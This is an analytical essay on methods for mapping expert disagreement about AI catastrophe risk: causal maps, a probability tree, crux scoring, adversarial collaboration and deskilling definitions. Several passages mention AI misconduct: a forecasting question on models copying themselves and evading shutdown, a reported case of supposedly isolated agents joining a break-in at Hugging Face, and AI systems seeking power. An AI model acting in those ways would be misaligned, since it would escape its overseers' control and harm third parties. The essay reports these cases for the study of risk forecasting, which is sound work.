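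B's remark 2 shows why the difference matters. On the MTAIR map, an arrow from skill to delegation would be correct, because low skill is evidence of high delegation. An arrow from delegation to skill would also be correct, but the map cannot have both because its arrows may not form a closed chain. The modeller has to choose a direction, and readers who take the arrow to be causal may draw the wrong conclusion about training. A's loop would again fit only if the modeller split the concepts by date. The map includes "creeping failures", in which people lose control without any AI or coalition seizing power, but it has the same difficulty representing any feedback that drives them.

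The map helps readers trace a disagreement about catastrophe back to earlier questions. Whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how fast AI could improve, which affects the risk of catastrophe. Two people with very different estimates of the risk may therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will be an agent.

The team also wanted to know how far each argument should move an estimate. For instance, comparisons with the brain may suggest that computers are already powerful enough for human-level AI. A critic might reply that training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one, so the necessary computing power is 30 years away. Someone else might answer that engineers can aim directly at their goal, which evolution could not do. An argument map would record these replies as two attacks, but a forecaster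 needs to know how many years each one adds to the estimate or subtracts from it.

The team planned to get such numbers from experts and combine them by simulation. They first wanted to check that experts understood the questions in the same way, since a predicted date for high-level machine intelligence means little if respondents define the term differently or reject the idea. They designed an exercise in which an expert sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups, explains the groups aloud, and may duplicate cards or add missing ones. An interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other experts would agree.

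When the team described this plan in 2021, they had tried the exercise only among themselves and had not found a good way to summarise the results. They based the map's structure mainly on the literature and their own understanding, with comments from outside researchers, so the map is better evidence of what the debate contains than of what any particular expert believes. Meyer has since built a system that extracts similar models from text (*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2025).

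### The doom-debate tree

The MTAIR team chose their hypotheses from a contested literature. A group at AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme, tried to find a structure that people could accept whatever they believed about AI. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, describes the result, an online tree in which readers enter their own probabilities.

Each point in the tree stands for a set of possible worlds, and the lines below it divide that set into parts that do not overlap. The lines therefore represent neither causes nor reasons. The first division separates worlds where AI makes a catastrophe more likely (D) from all the others. The probability of a catastrophe E within a chosen period is then:

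P(E) = P(D) · P(E given D) + P(not D) · P(E given not D)

If a reader enters 60 per cent for D, 20 per cent for a catastrophe if D holds and 5 per cent if it does not, the total probability of a catastrophe is 12 + 2 = 14 per cent. Raising the 20 per cent to 30 would add six percentage points, while raising the 60 per cent to 70 would add only 1.5. The website calculates this sensitivity for every entry. It also compares two people's entries to find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their larger views.

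The AI-driven worlds divide further by whether the main danger comes from one AI or several. Those with a single dangerous AI divide by whether it has an internal model of the danger and, if so, whether it expects the danger to occur. While trying to make these branches cover every case, the group realised they had been assuming that dangerous AIs want to cause harm. They had thought little about powerful, otherwise well-intentioned AIs that make mistakes, and came to consider this scenario much more likely than before.

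Readers objected that the tree leaves out what their estimates depend on, such as how fast AI will improve, whether current safety techniques will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. Some thought the branches about an AI's internal model were irrelevant. One of the builders replied that any shared structure will contain parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. That is a fair defence of including a branch, but it doesn't answer readers whose main reason is missing from the tree. People with opposite views can accept the tree's arithmetic because it assumes almost nothing about how a catastrophe would happen.

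The tree cannot represent A's loop. A thinks that rising delegation and falling skill occur in the same future and drive each other, but the tree's branches are alternatives, so each possible future belongs to only one of them. A and B might also enter identical probabilities, with most on the branch with several AIs, for different reasons.

A tree could represent A's loop as a series of events: whether delegation is high in 2030, whether skill is low in 2035, and whether delegation is higher still in 2040. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) recommends trees when experts describe a series of events and outcomes. But three yes-or-no events already produce eight branches, and each additional event doubles the number of branches. A would also have to enter separate probabilities for every date, even though A believes the same mechanism operates throughout.

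A member of the same project made a broader criticism in *are we locked into p doom*. One version of the tree had about a dozen points on what AI systems can do and only two on the environment around them. Many points also depended on definitions, such as whether an AI that is indifferent to people counts as misaligned, so a reader's probability for such a point partly reflects how they use the word. The author proposed defining doom as a trajectory in which conditions worsen faster than people can correct them. This definition suits slow change better because it compares two rates and doesn't require a single catastrophic event.

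### Causal Power

In *Causal Power* (August 2026), the Compact Institute, a policy organisation, maps published scenarios of AI's future to find the assumption on which they diverge. People usually read these scenarios as separate long essays. The points on the map are claims, and the arrows are again causal, showing the pathways between claims. The institute also plans to attach measurable indicators to the claims and place policies on the arrows they would weaken.

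It first breaks each scenario into atomic claims. A claim is atomic if someone could give it a single level of confidence without having to accept another claim as well. "Humans remain in the loop" fails this test, and the institute divides it into five:

1. A human has a position in the chain of decisions.
2. That human receives the information needed to evaluate the decision.
3. The human has time to act before the decision takes effect.
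4. The human has the authority to refuse.
5. A refusal has consequences.

An agency could satisfy claim 1 by putting an official's name on every decision, without satisfying the other four. The breakdown also helps distinguish A's view from B's. B would doubt claim 5, because an official who rejects an AI's decision may find that the agency has no other supplier. A would call the list incomplete, because an official can have all the necessary information but lack the skill to evaluate it. A person who gives each claim a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about 59 per cent.

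However, these five claims together define what it means for humans to remain in the loop, rather than describing what causes it. Linking them to the original statement with the same arrows a map uses for causes would confuse definition with causation.

One of the institute's examples compares *Gradual Disempowerment* with "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society slowly. The institute places the split between them at the claim that defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time. But it explains the split by the speed of adoption, which lags behind innovation in one scenario, while in the other competitive pressure on states speeds it up. Defence could gain on offence at either speed, so the speed of adoption looks like the better candidate for the split. Feedback from both sets of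 authors could confirm this. The institute intends to develop four or five maps with such feedback, so its first examples are best read as illustrations.

Causal arrows can form a loop, but loops conflict with another of the institute's principles, that claims should be resolvable, meaning that a judge can later determine whether they came true. For example, the institute replaces "AI can replace most human workers" with a question about whether an AI system will complete over 80 per cent of the tasks in a named set before 2030. Nothing that happens in 2035 can change the answer to that question, so no arrow can lead back to it from a later event. A's concepts can rise and fall repeatedly because they have no dates. To keep both the loop and the forecasts, the institute could draw A's undated map and attach a series of dated questions to each concept.

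The maps use Radiant, a prototype from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes maps whose points are forecasts, events, policies and trends. The arrows between them can represent dependencies and enabling conditions as well as causes, so users will need to label each arrow, or they may again confuse causes with reasons.

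### Crowded maps and false certainty

Critics say these maps become unreadable as they grow, and that neat boxes and exact numbers make guesses look like knowledge. The maps' builders largely agree. The MTAIR team titled one part of its introduction "The Model is (Already) Wrong" and asked readers to report what the model left out. The Compact Institute warns that a clean set of pathways can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports, and calls its maps contestable working models.

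To keep the maps readable, all three groups let users hide detail. MTAIR organizes its hypotheses into modules, the doom-debate tree has collapsible branches, and the Compact Institute draws a simple map of a whole scenario and a detailed one of a single part. This works if readers know what they are looking for. But a simple map might contain only the point "human oversight weakens", which A and B would both accept. If nobody opened the detailed map, they would miss the disagreement about skill and suppliers.

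The doom-debate tree deals with false precision by letting readers enter ranges. In one mode, the website combines all the lowest values to get one end of the final range and all the highest values to get the other. The mode its builders generally recommend draws each value independently at random, so high and low draws tend to cancel out and the final range is narrower. That range is too narrow if a reader's errors all lean the same way. Someone who is generally too pessimistic about AI will probably overestimate the danger on most branches, so the wider range would better reflect how far off their estimates could be.

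The website also offers ready-made worldviews of prominent people, which an AI system estimated from their public statements. The builders state that these people have not endorsed the estimates, but a user who compares two of the worldviews will still get exact numbers for a disagreement between people who may never have given any of those probabilities.

Ranges do not cover the possibility that the map's structure is wrong. The MTAIR team proposed to count this among its "meta-uncertainties", along with the unreliability of long-term forecasts, and to lower confidence in the map's results accordingly. Someone would still have to estimate the probability that an important hypothesis or arrow is missing. Asking A, B and C to correct the map would be more informative, because A could add the missing loop, whereas readers would learn from a lower confidence rating only that something might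 be wrong.

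## Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

An argument map can hold hundreds of claims, but only a few are likely to be cruxes, meaning that someone who changed their mind about the claim would also change their larger view. The most thorough search for cruxes about AI took place in 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, asked people with opposing views of the danger to look for them together.

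### Cruxes, disagreements and causes

Suppose researchers plan a six-month trial to see whether inspectors who let AI write their reports become worse at writing alone. Before it starts, A, B and C forecast its result. They also give the probability that by 2050 most public agencies will permanently depend on AI:

| Expert | Chance that the trial finds a loss of skill | Dependence, forecast now | If the trial finds a loss | If it finds none |
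|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 10% | 25% | 5% |

The trial is a crux for A and C, because its result would change their forecasts of dependence, but not for B, whose map has no arrow leading from skill. B and C disagree sharply about what the trial will find, but B's forecast would stay at 30 per cent even if B were wrong.

A double crux is a crux that two people share but expect different answers to, so whoever is wrong moves towards the other. The trial is a double crux for A and C. Their forecasts are 20 points apart now, and would be 10 points apart if the trial found a loss of skill and 5 if it did not. A and B agree today, but the trial would move them apart, by 5 points with one result and 20 with the other. A question like this can therefore show that two people based the same forecast on different causes.

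A crux can be evidence about an outcome without causing it. The trial, for example, would provide evidence about a causal link but wouldn't make agencies any more dependent. The institute's researchers believe that most participants in their study likewise treated an event such as new regulation as a sign of how dangerous AI had become, and didn't estimate the effect of the regulation itself. The participants' answers are therefore weak evidence of what they think would cause or prevent a catastrophe.

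### Two groups and eight weeks

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term adversarial collaboration. Each side of a dispute, often with the help of a neutral umpire, has to describe the other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change its view. Agreeing in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

The institute already had a disagreement to study from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Hadshar describes how the tournament took 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, through four stages of deliberation. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics replied that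 many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had stopped engaging as the tournament went on.

The follow-up was smaller and more intensive. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

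For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued on an online forum and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. From about 250 ideas for cruxes, the researchers selected 33 to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each.

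The larger question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The debate explained little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public responded to AI in the weeks after GPT-4's release. The medians also make the groups look more uniform than they were. By the end, the most worried sceptic's forecast was 2 per cent, while forecasts in the concerned group ranged from 2.4 to 55 per cent.

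### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor understanding of the other side, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and deeper differences in worldview.

The study found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that sceptics distrusted theories without real examples. Sceptics knew that the concerned group considered AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) an unsolved technical problem.

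When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, a reader commented that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because the two sides were multiplying the probabilities of different events, and people can know every argument on the other side but still miss how the arguments fit together. One participant explained that sceptics list the steps needed for extinction, whereas concerned participants list the steps needed for survival. If disaster requires four steps, each with a 30 per cent chance, the total risk is below 1 per cent. If survival requires four safeguards, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one fails.

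The researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Causal maps would allow a stricter test. One expert could draw another's map from memory, and the other expert could mark the errors.

### Measuring a crux

To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each answer would be expected to change one person's forecast, which they call its value of information. Let p be the person's current forecast of catastrophe and k the probability they give to the crux event. Let p₁ be their forecast if the event happens and p₂ their forecast if it does not. Then:

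value of information = k · D(p₁, p) + (1 − k) · D(p₂, p)

D(x, y) = x · log(x/y) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

D measures how far a new forecast x has moved from an old one y. It is logarithmic because the researchers thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often means more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent.

In their worked example, a participant puts the risk at 25 per cent. The crux event has a 20 per cent chance, and the risk would be 6.2 per cent if it happened and 29.7 per cent if it did not. The weighted average of these two conditional forecasts must equal the original forecast: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The researchers asked participants only for the first conditional forecast and calculated the second from this rule.

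The participant's forecast therefore has a 20 per cent chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80 per cent chance of rising by 4.7. The average size of the shift is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points.

How large that shift is depends on the measure. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move this forecast by 37.5 points on average, so the crux achieves a fifth of the greatest possible shift. On the logarithmic measure it achieves only about 5 per cent of the maximum, because a person at 29.7 per cent is still about as unsure as a person at 25. For the median participant, the most informative crux achieved 5.3 per cent of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics.

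A second measure, the value of discrimination, compares two people. If their forecasts are a and b, the disagreement between them is J = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and the measure is the amount by which they should expect it to shrink:

value of discrimination = J now − [k · J if the event happens + (1 − k) · J if it does not]

The two people usually give k different probabilities, so the researchers combine them by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A positive final result indicates a convergent crux, and a negative one indicates a divergent crux. Convergent cruxes include double cruxes and questions that move both people in the same direction by different amounts.

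### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael:

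| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The finding would push them further apart, because it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake. If METR found nothing, they would come closer, but only because Yael would worry less. The combined probability of a finding is 22 per cent, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35 per cent.

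Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1 per cent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 per cent. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove almost all of their disagreement. Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree mainly about what follows from the finding, and learning whether a cause is present does little to reconcile people who dispute its effect.

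The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far any crux can move them. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance to learning something that would raise it above 1 per cent. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, after a finding by METR, but gave that finding only a 1 per cent chance. Participants may also have pictured different events, with those who think AI harmless imagining a model that barely meets the criteria and those who fear it imagining one that resists a government.

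Otherwise the two groups had few cruxes in common. A theoretical solution to alignment that most specialists accepted would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25 to 2 per cent and left the sceptics' median unchanged. Questions about technologies capable of killing everyone, and about AI interfering in an election on its own initiative, mattered more to the sceptics. Six questions, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth before 2030, had no value for the median member of either group.

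One longer-term question divided people within both the sceptical and the concerned groups. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, ten participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would not change their forecasts. Some considered such growth evidence of dangerously powerful AI, and others considered it evidence that people had learned to control AI. This disagreement resembles the dispute between A and C over a plus or minus sign.

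All these figures depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may not be reliable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents, their median conditional forecast was 37 per cent, but with an hour it was 17 per cent. Many had also expected new policies to have little effect on their views, yet political attention to AI changed the views of several of them during the study.

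### The long term and differences in worldview

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

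The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat the similar thousand-year totals as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods. But as with A and B's identical forecasts, people who give similar totals may expect different causes, such as misuse by governments or AI with goals of its own.

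The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. For the sceptics, the most informative crux before 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether five named alignment researchers would become less worried. That second question was the most divergent in the study, because the median sceptic would have ignored the alignment researchers entirely.

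### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030, but there have already been developments on some. One is whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Millennium Prize problem or one of the mathematician David Hilbert's unsolved problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was found with AI in November 2026. The proof meets the question's condition if a panel agrees that AI supplied the key steps.

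In 2023 the median concerned participant had given such an event a 10 per cent chance, and the median sceptic 20 per cent. Their answers at the time implied that it should barely change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median would be 20 per cent if the event happened and about 24 per cent if it didn't, while the sceptics' would be 0.12 per cent if it happened and 0.10 per cent if it didn't.

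The METR question is still open. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the question also requires models to be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown.

There has been only partial progress on other questions. One was whether an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software that is better at writing AI software. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an agent from the company Weco rebuilt its own research software in eight days without supervision, but Weco had assigned it the task. Another was whether there would be an enforced international pause of at least six months. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, which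 is far from an enforced agreement. A collapse in AI investment, which would have reassured both groups, looks unlikely.

No published follow-up appears to have asked the 22 participants for new forecasts. Asking them again would be valuable even before 2030, because it could test whether they update as they said they would. The record so far gives little reason to trust one side over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups were badly wrong about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

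### Later exchanges

In July 2025, a two-day workshop brought together one author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly surpasses humans, and one author of "AI as Normal Technology". They and a third researcher, Nicholas Carlini, looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points on which both sets of authors agree. They expect AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, but think it might still fail in 2029 at simple tasks such as booking a flight. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. If AI as capable as the best humans at virtually everything arrived within a decade, they would all consider the normal-technology view to have failed.

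They still disagree about what automating AI research would cause. *AI 2027* argues that it would set off rapid gains, while the other side thinks progress would still have to wait for feedback from the real world. Until AI research is largely automated, both accounts predict much the same events, so questions about what will happen by a given date in the next few years cannot show which is right. For example, ARC Prize reported in November 2026 that a model had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted for its developer's models. Both sides had thought this possible by 2027 or 2028.

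Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either. The essay also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which looks too cautious after the mathematical results of 2026.

The authors said they would keep working together on measures to distinguish their two futures. A related project is CRUX, in which Kapoor and Narayanan test AI on long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the approach, but it shares no authors with *AI 2027*. In the second CRUX study, published in July 2026, agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and the papers' authors graded the results.

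According to MINT Research, 12 members of the team recorded predictions before the study. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the AI agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The predictions had covered what would happen, but the team then disagreed about why it happened, and whether the agents had lacked creativity, reasoned badly or become locked into early ideas. The team wants "adversarial collaborators" for future studies.

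An adversarial collaboration in psychology came closer to settling its dispute. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments that varied the faces and the communities. The error was larger when the group was also a minority in the viewer's community, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

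Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration without AI, so their study does not show that the language models caused the convergence. The camps may have converged because they could run a decisive experiment. Nobody can run one on extinction by 2100, but A and C could run one on how delegation affects skill.

### Three explanations for the small convergence

Poorly chosen crux questions may explain why participants in the 2023 study expected to still disagree after 2030. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power and resources, yet two questions meant to capture this had no value for the median member of either group. Better wording might have helped, although the failed search at the 2025 workshop suggests that good near-term cruxes are scarce. Poor questions cannot explain why eight weeks of argument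 changed so little, because none of the cruxes resolved during the study.

Differences in worldview would explain both results. If sceptics distrust any long theoretical argument about the future, hearing a better one will not change their minds. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast transcripts, gives a similar explanation. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also argues that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

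However, the researchers observed these habits of thought only in a debate about AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their general preferences. The researchers could test this by giving the same people a dispute in which the sceptics are the ones predicting something unprecedented.

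Social influence is the third possibility. Participants knew which camp they belonged to, and each group's best crux was a change of mind among its own peers. Another commenter observed that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by deciding that the danger is small. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' opinions as evidence, because if people they trust change their minds, something important has probably happened. Both explanations would lead to the same forecasts, but researchers could separate them by showing participants the reasons for a change of mind without revealing whose mind had changed, much as an argument Delphi does.

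Worldview has the most support of the three but is also the vaguest. It could mean different beliefs about how fast institutions adapt, how often warnings lead to action, or what kinds of evidence to trust. The first two are causal beliefs that an interviewer could put on a map.

### Slow change without a date

The study's definition of catastrophe left out most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If AI systems made every important decision while billions of people lived on in a large economy, the answer to the main question would still be no. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to expect AI to take over without an existential catastrophe. This counts as convergence with the sceptics in the results, though the participant had not become more confident that people would stay in control.

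The question about when AI will displace humans comes closer to gradual disempowerment, but the researchers asked for a date and did not look for cruxes behind it. The election crux has a similar gap because it counts only an AI that influences the result autonomously and intentionally. It would not cover voters who gradually let AI advise them on every choice.

Ranking cruxes one at a time also causes a problem for feedback loops. Suppose an official does not know whether delegation raises or lowers skill, or whether skill raises or lowers delegation, and considers each sign equally likely, independently of the other. The loop is reinforcing if the signs match, so the chance of a reinforcing loop is 50 per cent. If a trial shows that delegation lowers skill, the chance is still 50 per cent, because it depends on the other sign. Each question on its own therefore has zero value of information,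 and a ranking like the institute's would discard both, even though answering both would show whether the loop is reinforcing.

Researchers could ask for forecasts conditional on pairs of answers, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not do. With 33 cruxes there are 528 pairs, so researchers would need a way to choose among them. They could use causal maps, because these show which links belong to the same loop. The trial works as a double crux for A and C only because both already believe that skill lowers delegation, and their forecasts alone would not have revealed this shared belief.

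## Matching concepts across disciplines

Experts A and C both say that skill lowers delegation, but they agree only if they mean the same thing by "skill". In the example they do, because all three experts built their maps from the same four concepts. A psychologist, a sociologist and an economist who draw maps without a fixed list of concepts will choose their own words, so someone has to decide which concepts are the same before comparing the maps.

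An analyst matching concepts across disciplines can mistake two concepts for one because experts use the same word for both, or mistake one concept for two because experts use different words for it. Psychologists call these errors the jingle and jangle fallacies, respectively. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the same confusion in writing about AI. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to whether a model leaks personal details from its training data, or to freedom from government surveillance.

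### Three meanings of deskilling

In labour sociology, deskilling means that workers lose control over their craft. The idea comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). As Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Braverman described managers who break complex work into small, repetitive steps, keep the planning for themselves and leave workers to carry out the steps. Braverman wrote that under modern production the worker is "neither encouraged nor permitted to understand his or her work".

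Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often describe individuals as experiencing skill decay, which *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) defines as the loss of acquired skills through infrequent use or none. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, call much the same thing deskilling. A search for only one of these terms would miss work that uses only the other.

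Economists look at the demand for skilled labour. Krook cites Kunst's study of wages and employment in over 160 countries, which examined the falling demand for skilled production workers. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* describes technologies that replace moderately skilled workers while employment grows in both high-skill and low-skill occupations.

These three things can happen separately. Suppose three inspection agencies adopt AI, with these results:

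| Agency | Inspectors' control over their work | Their ability to write reports unaided | Demand for qualified inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| North: software dictates every step of a visit, but inspectors still write the reports | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| East: inspectors decide when to use AI, and let it write nearly everything | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| South: AI takes over half the inspections, and the remaining inspectors work as before | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |

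C would be surprised by the result at East, because C expects people to learn from the AI's drafts, but could readily accept the results at North and South. If A and C were surveyed on whether AI causes deskilling, both might say yes, C thinking of North and A of East, and the survey would record agreement on the one link they dispute.

Evidence for one meaning is also weak evidence for the others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. Even a flawless study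 would show only a loss of ability, not whether the doctors had lost control over their work or whether hospitals wanted fewer doctors.

Authors nevertheless switch between the meanings. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracks people's problem-solving over three waves and presents the results as support for Braverman's concerns. Its evidence is about how often participants consulted AI and how confident they were that they could solve and check problems themselves, whereas Braverman was writing about who controls the work.

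In Krook's account, firms adopt technology because it is efficient, deskilling follows, and overreliance on the technology reinforces the deskilling. A coder could draw this as a loop through "deskilling". However, Kunst's evidence is about demand for workers, while the evidence Krook cites on generative AI is about individuals' critical thinking. The loop closes only if falling demand also reduces people's ability. That is plausible, because few people train for jobs that are disappearing, but this link needs its own evidence.

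Researchers who study individual ability also define deskilling differently. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, counts only the loss of a skill that the learner once had. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) predicts that later generations of doctors will be more at risk of deskilling than the first to work with AI. Those later doctors may never acquire the skill, and the narrower definition would then exclude them. The remedies differ too, since a doctor who has lost a skill can resume practising it, while one who never had it needs to be taught.

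### Whose power, over whom

"Power" also has different meanings. B's concept is the power of AI providers over the agencies that depend on them. Slattery and colleagues have one category for the concentration of power among those who own or have access to AI, and another that includes AI systems that seek power for themselves. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents at work, mentions a shift of bargaining power from workers to employers. Chalkidis and Søgaard focus on technology companies' power to shape how society understands AI.

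Four experts with these different concerns could all draw a positive link from AI to "power". Breaking up a dominant provider might weaken B's loop, but it would not stop an AI system from seeking resources, and it would do little for workers if their employer could buy the same monitoring software from five small firms. The analyst can avoid most of this confusion by asking each expert whose power they mean, and over whom, and putting the answer in the label.

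### Renaming a concept

Two experts can mean the same thing and still name it from opposite ends. Suppose A had drawn the map with "deskilling", in the sense of lost ability, and the analyst renames the concept "skill" to match C's map. Every link that touches the concept must then change its sign. The table shows what happens if the analyst forgets:

| Link | A's sign with "deskilling" | Renamed only | Renamed and reversed | C's sign |
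|---|---|---|---|---|
| delegation → skill | + | + | − | + |
| skill → delegation | + | + | − | − |
| skill → ability to check | − | − | + | + |

Unless the signs are reversed, A seems to agree with C about the effect of delegation on skill, which is their only real disagreement. A also seems to contradict C on both of the links they agree about.

The general rule is:

new sign = (s of the cause) × (old sign) × (s of the effect)

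Here s is −1 for a concept whose direction the analyst has reversed, and 1 for any other. A link between two reversed concepts therefore keeps its sign. If A had also written "inability to check", the link from deskilling to inability to check would be positive. After the analyst reversed both concepts, the link from skill to ability to check would also be positive.

Checking the loops will not reveal the mistake. A's loop has one link into the renamed concept and one link out, so the product of their signs is positive whether the analyst forgets both reversals, (+)(+) = +, or makes both, (−)(−) = +. For the same reason, the indirect effect of delegation on the ability to check is negative either way. If the analyst reverses only one of the loop's two links, A's reinforcing loop becomes a balancing one. The simplest safeguard is to read the renamed links back to the expert, since A would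 immediately object to "more delegation leads to more skill".

Reversing the signs also assumes that the two names are opposite ends of one scale. "Deskilling" can instead mean the speed at which skill is falling. An agency whose inspectors lost their skills years ago has no deskilling today, but it also has very little skill. The opposite of Braverman's deskilling is control over one's work, so an analyst who renamed it "skill" would replace the concept as well as reverse it.

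### Ways of merging concepts

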